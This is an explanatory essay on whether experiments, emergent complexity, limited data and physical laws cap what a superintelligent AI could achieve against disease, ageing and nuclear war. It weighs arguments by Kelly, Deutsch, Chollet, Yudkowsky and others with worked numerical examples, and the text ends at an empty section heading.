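# Physical and biological limits on what AI can solve, from disease to nuclear war

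## The claim that intelligence is not enough, and how to test it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers aim to build superintelligence, an AI that would be far better than the best people at almost all thinking tasks but still bound by physical law. Enthusiasts hope that it would cure most diseases, slow or stop ageing and remove the danger of nuclear war, and some expect this soon after it arrives. Other writers doubt that intelligence is enough. They think progress on these problems is held back by a shortage of experiments, the time cells need to grow and patients need to recover, and the lack of any way to predict how a living body or a group of rival states will behave.

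As of December 2026, no public AI meets that definition of superintelligence. But AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

### The argument in its authors' terms

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist and science writer, writes in an essay for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily that the laws of emergent physical and biological systems limit the power of AI, and that experiment and understanding limit it too. Emergence here means regular behaviour of a whole system that nobody can in practice derive from the laws of its parts, as nobody can derive a fever from the equations of chemistry. Experiment is a limit because people can learn some facts only by trying things out. Understanding is a limit because people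 may have a prediction or a lot of data and still not know why something happens. Jogalekar counts nuclear war among the problems AI cannot solve.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had worked out the part about experiment in more detail years earlier, on his blog, in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). Thinkism is his name for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. His target was a scenario then current among people who expected a "singularity", a sudden burst of progress driven by self-improving AI. In that scenario a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later receives by courier the parts of a machine that builds better machines. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay better known by its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, repeated the argument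 and added to it. Put together, the two texts give these steps:

1. Nobody knows enough about how the body works to cure cancer or lengthen life, and the missing facts are not in the existing literature. Reading all of it and thinking hard would not supply them.
2. The facts must come from experiments, and a great many of them. The results often contradict one another, so they call for further experiments before anyone can form the right hypothesis.
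3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. In particle physics the wait is for the apparatus: physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.
4. Simulation does not remove the wait. A model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and someone still has to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.
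5. A superintelligence would therefore have "thoughts but not results" until it had built prototypes and watched them fail, and the world would often set the pace.

The third step is hard to dispute for any single experiment. The argument depends more on the first step, which has less support. Kelly asserts that the literature lacks the answers but offers no way to tell how much a far better reader could learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, replies that a better mind would need much less evidence than people do. The fourth step is true of a complete simulation, but a simulation can leave out details that don't affect the question asked. Kelly also doesn't estimate how many experiments a cure would take. Intelligence could have its largest effect on that number, because whoever chooses experiments better needs fewer of them.

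In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a participant who works on machine learning for drugs makes a similar point from experience. The field very rarely lacks interesting ideas at the start, the participant explains, but testing each one is expensive, and most of the trouble comes at the clinical stage, where companies try drugs on patients. Testing is a bottleneck, meaning that it sets the pace of the whole process and speeding up the other steps gains little. The returns to intelligence (how much more gets done when more or better thinking is added and all else stays the same) may therefore be low for thinking up new drugs and much higher for picking the few that deserve a trial. The participant went to work closer to the clinical stage for this reason. This is a reason to apply AI to a different part of the problem, and it gives little support to the view that AI cannot help.

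### Doubts about whether superintelligence will come at all

Four of the five objections in the 2017 essay concern whether superintelligence can exist or will arrive. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless; that no mind is truly general, because a design that does everything isn't the best at anything; that copying human thought in silicon would cost too much; and that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. Only the fifth objection is about thinkism, and it does not depend on the others. Kelly made the argument about experiments in 2008, even though he then thought it very possible that a machine smarter than people would emerge by 2045 or long before.

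The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten answered the point that intelligence has many dimensions in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's technology policy centre, CITP. A baseball centre fielder needs separate skills for running, throwing and hitting, yet every professional is far better at the position than Felten because they are better at each skill. A machine could surpass people in the same way, gradually, in one skill after another. The definition of superintelligence avoids the objection that nobody has an equally clear list of the skills that make up thinking, because it refers to tasks, such as proving a theorem or designing an experiment, on which people can compare performance without a theory of what intelligence is. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses the word in much the same sense, for an intelligence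 that far exceeds human intelligence "across the board".

In October 2026, Kelly still wrote on The Technium that he found a world of mostly invisible AI more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". The difference matters little here, because many small AIs would have to wait as long for cells to divide as one large AI would.

Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Whether or not he is right, this is a claim about what engineers can build. Someone who says that superintelligence would fail to cure cancer has to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that it exists. Discussions that mix the two claims tend to go in circles, because a sceptic who is challenged about experiments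 switches to the difficulty of building superintelligence, and vice versa.

### The opposing view

Those who expect much more from AI mostly accept that a bound exists, but they deny that anyone has shown it to lie near human ability. Human brains evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and there is no particular reason why evolution should have reached the best that matter can do. In games, the range of human ability turned out to be narrow. Scott Alexander recounts in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that in 1997 the best program for the board game Go won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old, who played under an eleven-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms, and by March 2016 one had beaten Lee Sedol, among the strongest players alive. On this view, a superintelligence would also think of cheaper experiments, better instruments and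 routes to a cure that no person has considered, so the delays human researchers face are a poor guide to the delays it would face.

The examples from Go and mathematics are good evidence about the limits of thinking, but weaker evidence about medicine. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and a computer can check a proof, without waiting for results from patients. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. He expects large gains in medicine, but thinks the physical world will still slow them.

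### Ceilings and delays

A ceiling limits what anyone can achieve, however much intelligence they apply. For example, no engineer will ever build a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. A delay limits only how soon they can achieve it, as when a vaccine needs three years of testing.

Kelly writes that no AI could think about past fission experiments and come up with working fusion "in a day". Readers tend to forget the last three words, and so mistake a claim about speed for a claim that AI could never work out fusion by thinking alone.

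Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a working reactor takes twenty prototypes, built one after another. Each takes three years to build and run, and human engineers then spend two years deciding what to change. They finish after 20 × (3 + 2) = 100 years. An AI that thinks instantly, but no better than the engineers, saves only the time spent deciding and finishes after 20 × 3 = 60 years. An AI that also learns more from each failure, and so needs only six prototypes, finishes after 6 × 3 = 18 years. Even a designer who gets it right the first time needs three years to build and run the one prototype. So Kelly is correct that it will not happen in a day and that building and running the apparatus limits how fast the work can go, but the reactor gets built in every one of these cases.

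Most of what Kelly wrote has this form. He says that discoveries will not be instant and that AI will probably speed them up a good deal. He writes that immortality will need many generations of experiments before it "is gained", which implies that it is possible. He sometimes makes the stronger claim, as when he predicts that the singularity will keep retreating and never arrive, or that AI cannot think its way to solving the world's problems. But the reasons he gives there are still reasons to expect a delay.

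Kelly's one real argument for a ceiling is in his 2017 essay. He reasons that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. It is plausible that intelligence is finite, but that doesn't tell us how far away the limit is. Speed is finite too, yet the speed of light is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter. AI has also since proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so humans were not at the limit, at least in mathematics. Kelly did acknowledge that he might be wrong.

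Jogalekar makes a different kind of claim, that nuclear war will remain beyond what AI can solve. Slow experiments cannot establish this, because they only show that a solution would take time. Kelly's steps do not help much either, since they concern cells and colliders rather than why governments go to war. If Jogalekar's conclusion holds, it must rest on the behaviour of emergent systems, the fact that adversaries can think too, or the physical limits on missile defences.

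Optimists make the reverse mistake. They show that no law of physics forbids a cure, then talk as if a superintelligence would therefore deliver one within days. The courier scenario, for example, allowed two days for the post and no time for setbacks.

A delay can still be decisive. A cure that is eighteen years away cannot help a patient with two years to live. If the number of experiments needed grows fast enough with the difficulty of the problem, the wait may exceed the life of the sun, and the distinction between slow and impossible no longer matters in practice. When someone says that AI "cannot" do something, it helps to ask by when, and what would change if the deadline moved.

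### What would count as solved

"Curing disease" can mean anything from a better cancer drug to the end of death, and Kelly moves from one to the other within a paragraph. By a workable standard, a disease is solved when doctors have a treatment or vaccine, proven in people, that lets nearly everyone who has the disease, or would have caught it, live about as long and as well as people without it. Smallpox meets this standard because vaccination had wiped it out by 1980. HIV comes close wherever patients can get the drugs, although the drugs do not remove the virus. Disease in general is solved when the main causes of death and disability meet the standard. Stopping ageing is a further, harder goal, and failing at it would not count against success with cancer. Disease is also thousands of separate problems, so a limit that blocks one cure may not affect the others.

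Nuclear war does not divide up like that. One could call it solved if defences stopped nearly every warhead, or if the chance of anyone starting such a war became very small and stayed small. Requiring a chance of zero would be too strict. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% a year it is about 10%, and at 0.01% about 1%. Most people would probably call the problem solved at around that last level. If a solution takes thirty years to arrive and the chance is 1% a year until then, the chance of war before it arrives is 26%. A nuclear war may also leave the world no second attempt, whereas a researcher whose drug fails can try another.

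### The checks

A claim that AI can or cannot solve such a problem bundles together several questions, and the answers have different consequences.

| Question | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Do the laws of physics allow the result? | A ceiling |
| Does the evidence already in hand contain the answer? | A delay, while people or machines gather more |
| Can anyone predict the system, or at least steer it by repeated correction? | A ceiling, if both fail |
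| Can a computer work out how a cell or a body behaves from its parts? | A delay, since the real thing must stand in for the model |
| How many laboratory experiments does the answer take, and how fast can they run? | A delay |
| How long must trials in people last? | A delay |
| Could defences stop the missiles in a nuclear war? | A ceiling on protection by technical means |
| Could AI keep leaders from starting one? | A ceiling on prevention, if no arrangement would hold |

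Physics comes first, because if it rules out a solution, the other questions don't matter. For disease, the next question is how long the whole path from idea to cure takes, given that some delays overlap and some shrink when the thinking improves. The nuclear questions also bear on the inference from "AI cannot solve everything" to "AI cannot destroy us", which needs a separate argument.

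## Whether the laws of physics allow the result

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch states the general principle behind the first check, which is that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid.

### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch (2012) argues in *Constructor Theory* that the only obstacles to a possible task are a lack of knowledge and a lack of resources. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. If some other obstacle would block such a task whatever anyone learned, then the statement "nobody can ever overcome this obstacle" would itself be a law of nature, and the task would not have been possible after all.

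The argument works partly because Deutsch uses the word "law" broadly. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* remarks that the principle sounds like the tautology that we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it. If emergent systems made it permanently impossible to end nuclear war, as Jogalekar believes, Deutsch would have to count that fact among the laws of nature, so the principle cannot refute Jogalekar. But it suggests asking anyone who says "never" whether the obstacle would stop every possible design or only the one under discussion. Deutsch's example is a perpetual motion machine. An inventor who hears that the axle exerts too little torque will fit a better axle, but can stop once they understand that the machine would break a conservation law.

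Deutsch applies this to medicine in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of the book. He argues that a sick person is a physical object, and no known law forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, so there must be a way to do it. He thinks the same of ageing. His one exception is brain damage that has destroyed the information that made up the patient's personality. This limit probably applies to late dementia, where a treatment might halt the disease without bringing back lost memories.

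Deutsch adds that, for any given deadline and budget, either physics forbids a cure within those limits or there is a way to achieve it. So physics can allow a cure but rule out achieving it by a given date. For example, a treatment might need a new liver of roughly 200 billion cells. Growing it from one cell takes 38 doublings, or 38 days if the cells divide once a day. Starting from a million cells cuts this to 18 days.

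Both sides can use Deutsch's principle. Optimists can take from it that there is no limit on curing disease. But Deutsch also follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientific theories are guesses, which observation tests. Kelly could therefore accept the optimists' point and reply that the missing knowledge has to come from tests, which take time.

The world has gone more than eighty years without a nuclear war, so avoiding one is clearly physically possible, although a defence that stops nearly every missile may not be.

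### Animals that resist cancer and ageing

The absence of a known law against a result is fairly weak evidence that physics allows it, since there could be an obstacle nobody has noticed. Some animals provide better evidence. A bowhead whale can weigh a thousand times as much as a person, with about a thousand times as many cells, and still live for 200 years. About 40% of people in rich countries get cancer at some point, which corresponds to an average of −ln(0.6), or about 0.5, cancers per person over some 80 years. If whale cells turned cancerous at the human rate, an average whale would develop around 500 cancers in its first 80 years. No whale could survive that, so whale bodies must suppress cancer hundreds of times better per cell than human bodies do.

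Elephants have about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one. Naked mole-rats, which are about the size of mice, rarely get cancer and can live for more than thirty years, compared with three or four for a mouse. A large, warm-blooded body can therefore go without cancer for longer than any human life, and a small one can age far more slowly than its size would suggest.

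This does not show that anyone can alter an adult human to match. In Deutsch's terms, a task has a starting state and an end state. The animals show that something like the end state can exist, but not how to reach it from a sixty-year-old person. A whale has its defences in every cell from conception. An adult human has tens of trillions of cells, many of which already carry harmful mutations, and a treatment would have to reach most of them without disrupting anything else. Changing even a single gene can also cause harm. Mice engineered to have an overactive form of the TP53 protein got fewer tumours but aged early. Mice engineered later, with extra copies of the gene under normal control, got fewer tumours and aged normally, but they too had the change from the embryo onwards.

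Doctors have managed the transfer in a few cases. Some people lack a working copy of CCR5, a protein that HIV normally needs to enter cells, and a handful of adults have lost all trace of HIV after bone marrow transplants from such donors. Others keep making fetal haemoglobin all their lives, which protects them from the effects of sickle-cell disease. An approved gene-editing treatment now switches its production back on in patients' own blood-forming cells. Both treatments work because doctors can take blood-forming cells from a body and put cells back. Nobody can do this with a brain, so the existence of long-lived animals gives much more hope for treating blood diseases than for treating dementia.

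### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Some of the most ambitious hopes for medicine, and the courier scenario that Kelly attacked, depend on machines that build things molecule by molecule. K. Eric Drexler proposed such "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought they were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two.

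Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold each atom, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) do. Smalley then granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, a concession that Drexler's Foresight Institute later stressed. But he added that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel.

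Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right orientation and prevent most side reactions by keeping other molecules away. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but mostly the wrong one, because the right one requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that position alone could control very few reactions.

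Smalley's argument about fingers, like the one about the axle, rules out only one design, which Drexler had not proposed. His point about the short list is much stronger, but it is a guess about how many reactions would work, and only calculation and experiment can settle it. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that many enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. Neither man named a law of physics that forbids assemblers. But Drexler had only calculations for single steps and no working machine, and a factory needs a great many steps to work together.

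Researchers have since built parts of what Drexler described. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins amino acids in order. It takes about half a day to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds around twenty a second. In 2018 a Harvard group used laser beams to bring two atoms together into one molecule. Protein designers have gone furthest, and can now make working proteins unlike any in nature. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. This may not matter much for medicine, because the body is mostly water and machines that work in water suit it.

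### How much computing physics allows

Physics also limits the AI's own computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, that is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer at that temperature using one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

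A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s does about 2 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, so a gigawatt of such chips does about 2 × 10²¹ a second. Each operation erases many bits. If it erases around a thousand, which is only a rough guess, physics allows about 175,000 times as much computing as today's chips get from the same power. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower at lower temperatures, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit altogether.

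Energy limits allow machine thinking far beyond the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine only as efficient as a brain could do the work of fifty million brains on a gigawatt. But engineers may not be able to get close to Landauer's bound, and more computing may not bring proportionally greater results. In a brute-force search, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, so 175,000 times as much computing adds only 17 choices. Chaos similarly limits the gain from extra computing in forecasting.

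### Whether intelligence levels off near people

Intelligence itself could also have a limit. Kelly suggested on The Technium that people may already be at it, and the AI researcher François Chollet has a more exact version of this idea. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he concludes that this efficiency must have a best possible value. On this view, adding intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and past some point the improvement is marginal. Chollet grants that smart people are not quite at the limit and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

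MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives an example that shows where this is right and where it may fail. In the first case, a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A simple rule due to Laplace estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a couple of hundred flips the rule gives about 73%, and no genius could do noticeably better. In the second case, the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever. The rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so it always favours tails and is right two times in three. A person who spots the pattern is right nearly every time. A learner can therefore be close to perfect on one kind of problem and miss a simple pattern in another, and we cannot tell from Chollet's definition whether people are in that position.

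Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that tools don't remove the limits of human thinking. People can consider only about seven things at once, and although a notebook can store five hundred variables, it doesn't let anyone see how they all depend on one another. Towell contrasts this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which takes account of interactions throughout a whole protein at once. Chollet, who claims that people with tools are near the limit of intelligence, could answer that AlphaFold is a tool people made. But if AI counts as a tool, his claim doesn't imply any limit on AI.

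The limits under which human brains evolved do not apply to a data centre. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, lists the width of the birth canal and the random misfiring of neurons that are too small among these limits. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories a resting person burns.

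Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, comes closest to a direct test. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need on their first try. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

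Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with the higher score. But the higher score seems the fairer comparison, because human players also remember their own reasoning. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result shows that the median person is not at the limit, even on Chollet's measure, but it does not refute Chollet, who was talking about smart people. It also cannot show how far the limit lies above smart people, because every game has a shortest solution that no player can beat.

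Mathematics is harder for Chollet to explain, because tools did not bring people close to the limit there. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years when an AI disproved it in 2026, and mathematicians had computers for much of that time. But AI progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model that had settled another old conjecture, about networks, but still did badly at simple puzzle games.

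Much greater intelligence doesn't make up for every disadvantage. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. The estimate is based on the usual values of the pieces, and the essay reports no such match. Outside chess, an AI can try to remove a disadvantage, for example by paying for a laboratory if it lacks one.

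Even if Chollet is right, the gains could be very large, because people can copy an AI. Noahpinion points out that more data centres mean more AI researchers working at once, while the number of human researchers depends on the birth rate. Fifty million machine scientists, each no better than the best human scientist, would do an enormous amount of thinking, but they would have to share the same data, laboratories and patients.

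## What can be worked out from evidence already in hand

Machine scientists could start work on a disease without new experiments, using the papers, patient records and genetic data that people have already collected. Kelly claims that the missing facts are not in this evidence. Whether that is right depends on how much people now miss in the evidence, and on whether it bears on the question at all.

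### How much one observation can tell

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case for better thinking. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140, and one night the stars begin to flicker, one change a second. After about seven weeks the flickering has conveyed about four million bits, which encode a picture. Physicists work out that it is a flat projection of objects in a space with five dimensions. Another picture comes every ten years, and by the fifth, the physicists' theory predicts the picture almost exactly. The senders are slow and not very intelligent creatures who are running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans, who stand for an AI, eventually outwit the creatures, who stand for us.

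Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) eliminates at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses predicting "yes" have total probability p. A yes then eliminates 1 − p and a no eliminates p, so the observation eliminates p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of ½ when p is ½.

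Repeated halving narrows a search very quickly. If exactly one of 4,000 existing drugs cures a disease, and each is equally likely to be the cure, twelve accurate yes-or-no facts that each rule out about half the remaining drugs would identify it, because 2¹² is 4,096. Trying the drugs one at a time would take about 2,000 tests on average. Raw bits are also easy to collect. A single 640-by-480-pixel frame from an old webcam contains about 7.4 million bits, more than the first picture in the story.

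Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might rank below Newton's but would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". His standard for using data efficiently is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight and discards those that conflict with the data. It needs infinite computing power, so no real machine can carry it out. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to that efficiency.

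### Data that do not bear on the question

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a reply titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal grants that an AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that things can accelerate. After that the gains shrink fast, because frame 2,001 shows hardly anything that the first 2,000 did not. The amount of data also matters less than its relevance, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on would record a lot of useless data.

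Yudkowsky had made the same exception, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So the two disagree about whether a video of apples has any usable connection to the law of gravity.

According to Newton, two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the force is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, with no other force acting, each apple moves ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10², or about 1.3 nanometres. (The acceleration and distance in titotal's post are about thirteen times too small, but this does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as hard.

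More video would not help much. Averaging n clips divides a random error by √n, so if each ten-second clip lets the AI measure the movement to within a millimetre, getting the error down to 1.3 nanometres takes about 600 billion clips, or some 190,000 years of video. Even that would not be enough if two apples side by side always disturb the air in a way that nudges them together, because averaging cannot remove an error that is in the same direction every time.

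Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in 1798, but he needed an apparatus to do it. He used lead balls of about 160 kg to attract smaller ones hung from a thin wire, and he enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. The force was more than 50,000 times the pull between two apples.

The video would also mislead a viewer who had never heard of the Earth. Two apples fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract. An accelerating spaceship would explain the fall just as well. According to general relativity, no measurement within a small enough region can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

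Commenters on the post replied that titotal had attacked a stronger claim than the one in the story. Deducing a theory requires finding that the evidence favours it over its rivals, while considering it only requires having it on a list. A machine that had explored a lot of mathematics might well have general relativity on its list, since the equations are short for anyone who knows the geometry. This seems right, but the weaker claim is much less useful. A doctor needs the treatment that works, and a list of a million treatments that includes it is little help until most of the others are ruled out.

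Some commenters estimated that a program stating the equations might take a few thousand bits, far fewer than a photograph contains. But the AI would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet, at a piece of fruit, and describing those facts takes many more bits than describing the laws. Others thought that colours, shadows and water droplets in a real photograph would reveal how light and matter behave. But an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour, and its noise would hide most of the fine detail. titotal's two pictures contained no such detail, because both were computer graphics and nobody had programmed general relativity into them.

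Computers have rediscovered physical laws from data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell gave a program the recorded positions of swinging pendulums, and within two days it had found equations for their energy. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an early online debate about Yudkowsky's claim, one participant argued that results like this should raise everyone's estimate of what a superintelligence could do. Such results do justify a somewhat higher estimate, but people had built the pendulums, removed most outside disturbances and decided what to record, and titotal thinks no amount of intelligence can replace that work.

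Einstein needed very little data to develop general relativity, but he did need some. An early version of the theory, from 1913, implied that Mercury's orbit should turn by an extra 18 arcseconds a century, whereas astronomers had measured about 43. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43. The astronomers' figure had been in print for more than thirty years. It came from generations of telescope observations of Mercury, and nobody could have worked it out by watching objects fall on Earth.

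### Inventions that waited for an idea

As titotal acknowledges, a real AI would start with the scientific literature rather than three frames of video. *Think Twice* (2013), an online reply to Kelly, argues from history that this literature could contain many unnoticed discoveries. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, used some thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the sun, moon and planets, and nothing as complex followed for about 1,400 years. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could apparently have made hot-air balloons, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to show cells came only in the seventeenth century.

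Hindsight makes some of these inventions look easier than they were. The Montgolfier brothers lined the cloth of their balloon with paper, which the Romans did not have. The telescope is a better example. A simple one needs a convex lens and a concave lens, and spectacle makers sold both from around 1450, yet the first firm record of a telescope dates from 1608. The historian Rolf Willach argues that early lenses were too uneven near the rim, and that the decisive step was to cover the rim. If so, people went without telescopes for a century and a half because they lacked an idea that was easy to carry out.

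*Think Twice* also mentions a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits. This is plausible because 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. But the respondents had all seen Napoleon before, so they used a few bits to choose among faces they already knew. This kind of recognition helps less with a disease mechanism that nobody has observed.

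### Treatments in old papers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up, tend to have thick blood and overactive platelets, the cells that start clots. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood and calms platelets. Swanson, who had no laboratory, combined the two findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, which doctors later tested.

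Doctors published a trial of 32 patients in 1989. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the eleven who took fish oil no longer had attacks when the doctors chilled their hands, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The trial was too small to settle much, but it suggested that Swanson was at least partly right. It also gave information about which patients benefit, which he could not have found in the two sets of papers.

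Swanson found his connection by reading, but nobody can read enough to check the 72 million pairs that 4,000 drugs and, say, 18,000 diseases would make. David Fajgenbaum's group at the University of Pennsylvania used an AI tool to score about 4,000 existing drugs against one rare illness, idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, in which an overactive immune system damages the patient's organs. The top-ranked drug was adalimumab, an arthritis treatment that blocks TNF, a protein that drives inflammation. In February 2025 the group reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a patient who had been about to enter hospice care had been in remission on the drug for almost two years. It also found that immune cells from people with the disease produced more TNF than cells from healthy people, which would explain why the drug worked.

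One recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, especially because doctors write up their successes more often than their failures. Only a trial could show how many other patients would respond. But the patient got adalimumab quickly because doctors had prescribed it for other conditions since 2002 and knew its risks, which they would not have known for a new molecule.

Kelly's first step therefore looks too strong. The existing literature contains some treatments that nobody has noticed, and a better reader would find more. We can't tell from these two cases how many there are, or whether they include cures for the most common diseases.

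### Mathematics needs no outside evidence

A proof requires only axioms and definitions, so a mathematician who is stuck needs more thought rather than more measurements. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859 by Bernhard Riemann, implies a tight bound on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Computers have checked more than twelve trillion cases and found no exception, but this proves nothing about the infinitely many that remain.

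In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a smaller result along the way. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Nobody had measured anything new about the world in between. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

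The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. On the same day as the proof, Alpöge and a colleague also announced an answer to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

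Jogalekar's worry about understanding does apply here. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. In medicine this would often be good enough. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still argue about how they work.

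The more serious difference between mathematics and medicine is that mathematicians choose their premises, whereas the premises of medicine are facts about bodies. A superintelligence could draw every conclusion that follows from what people know about Castleman disease and still not know how much TNF a particular patient produces until someone takes a blood sample.

### Signs that a problem lacks data

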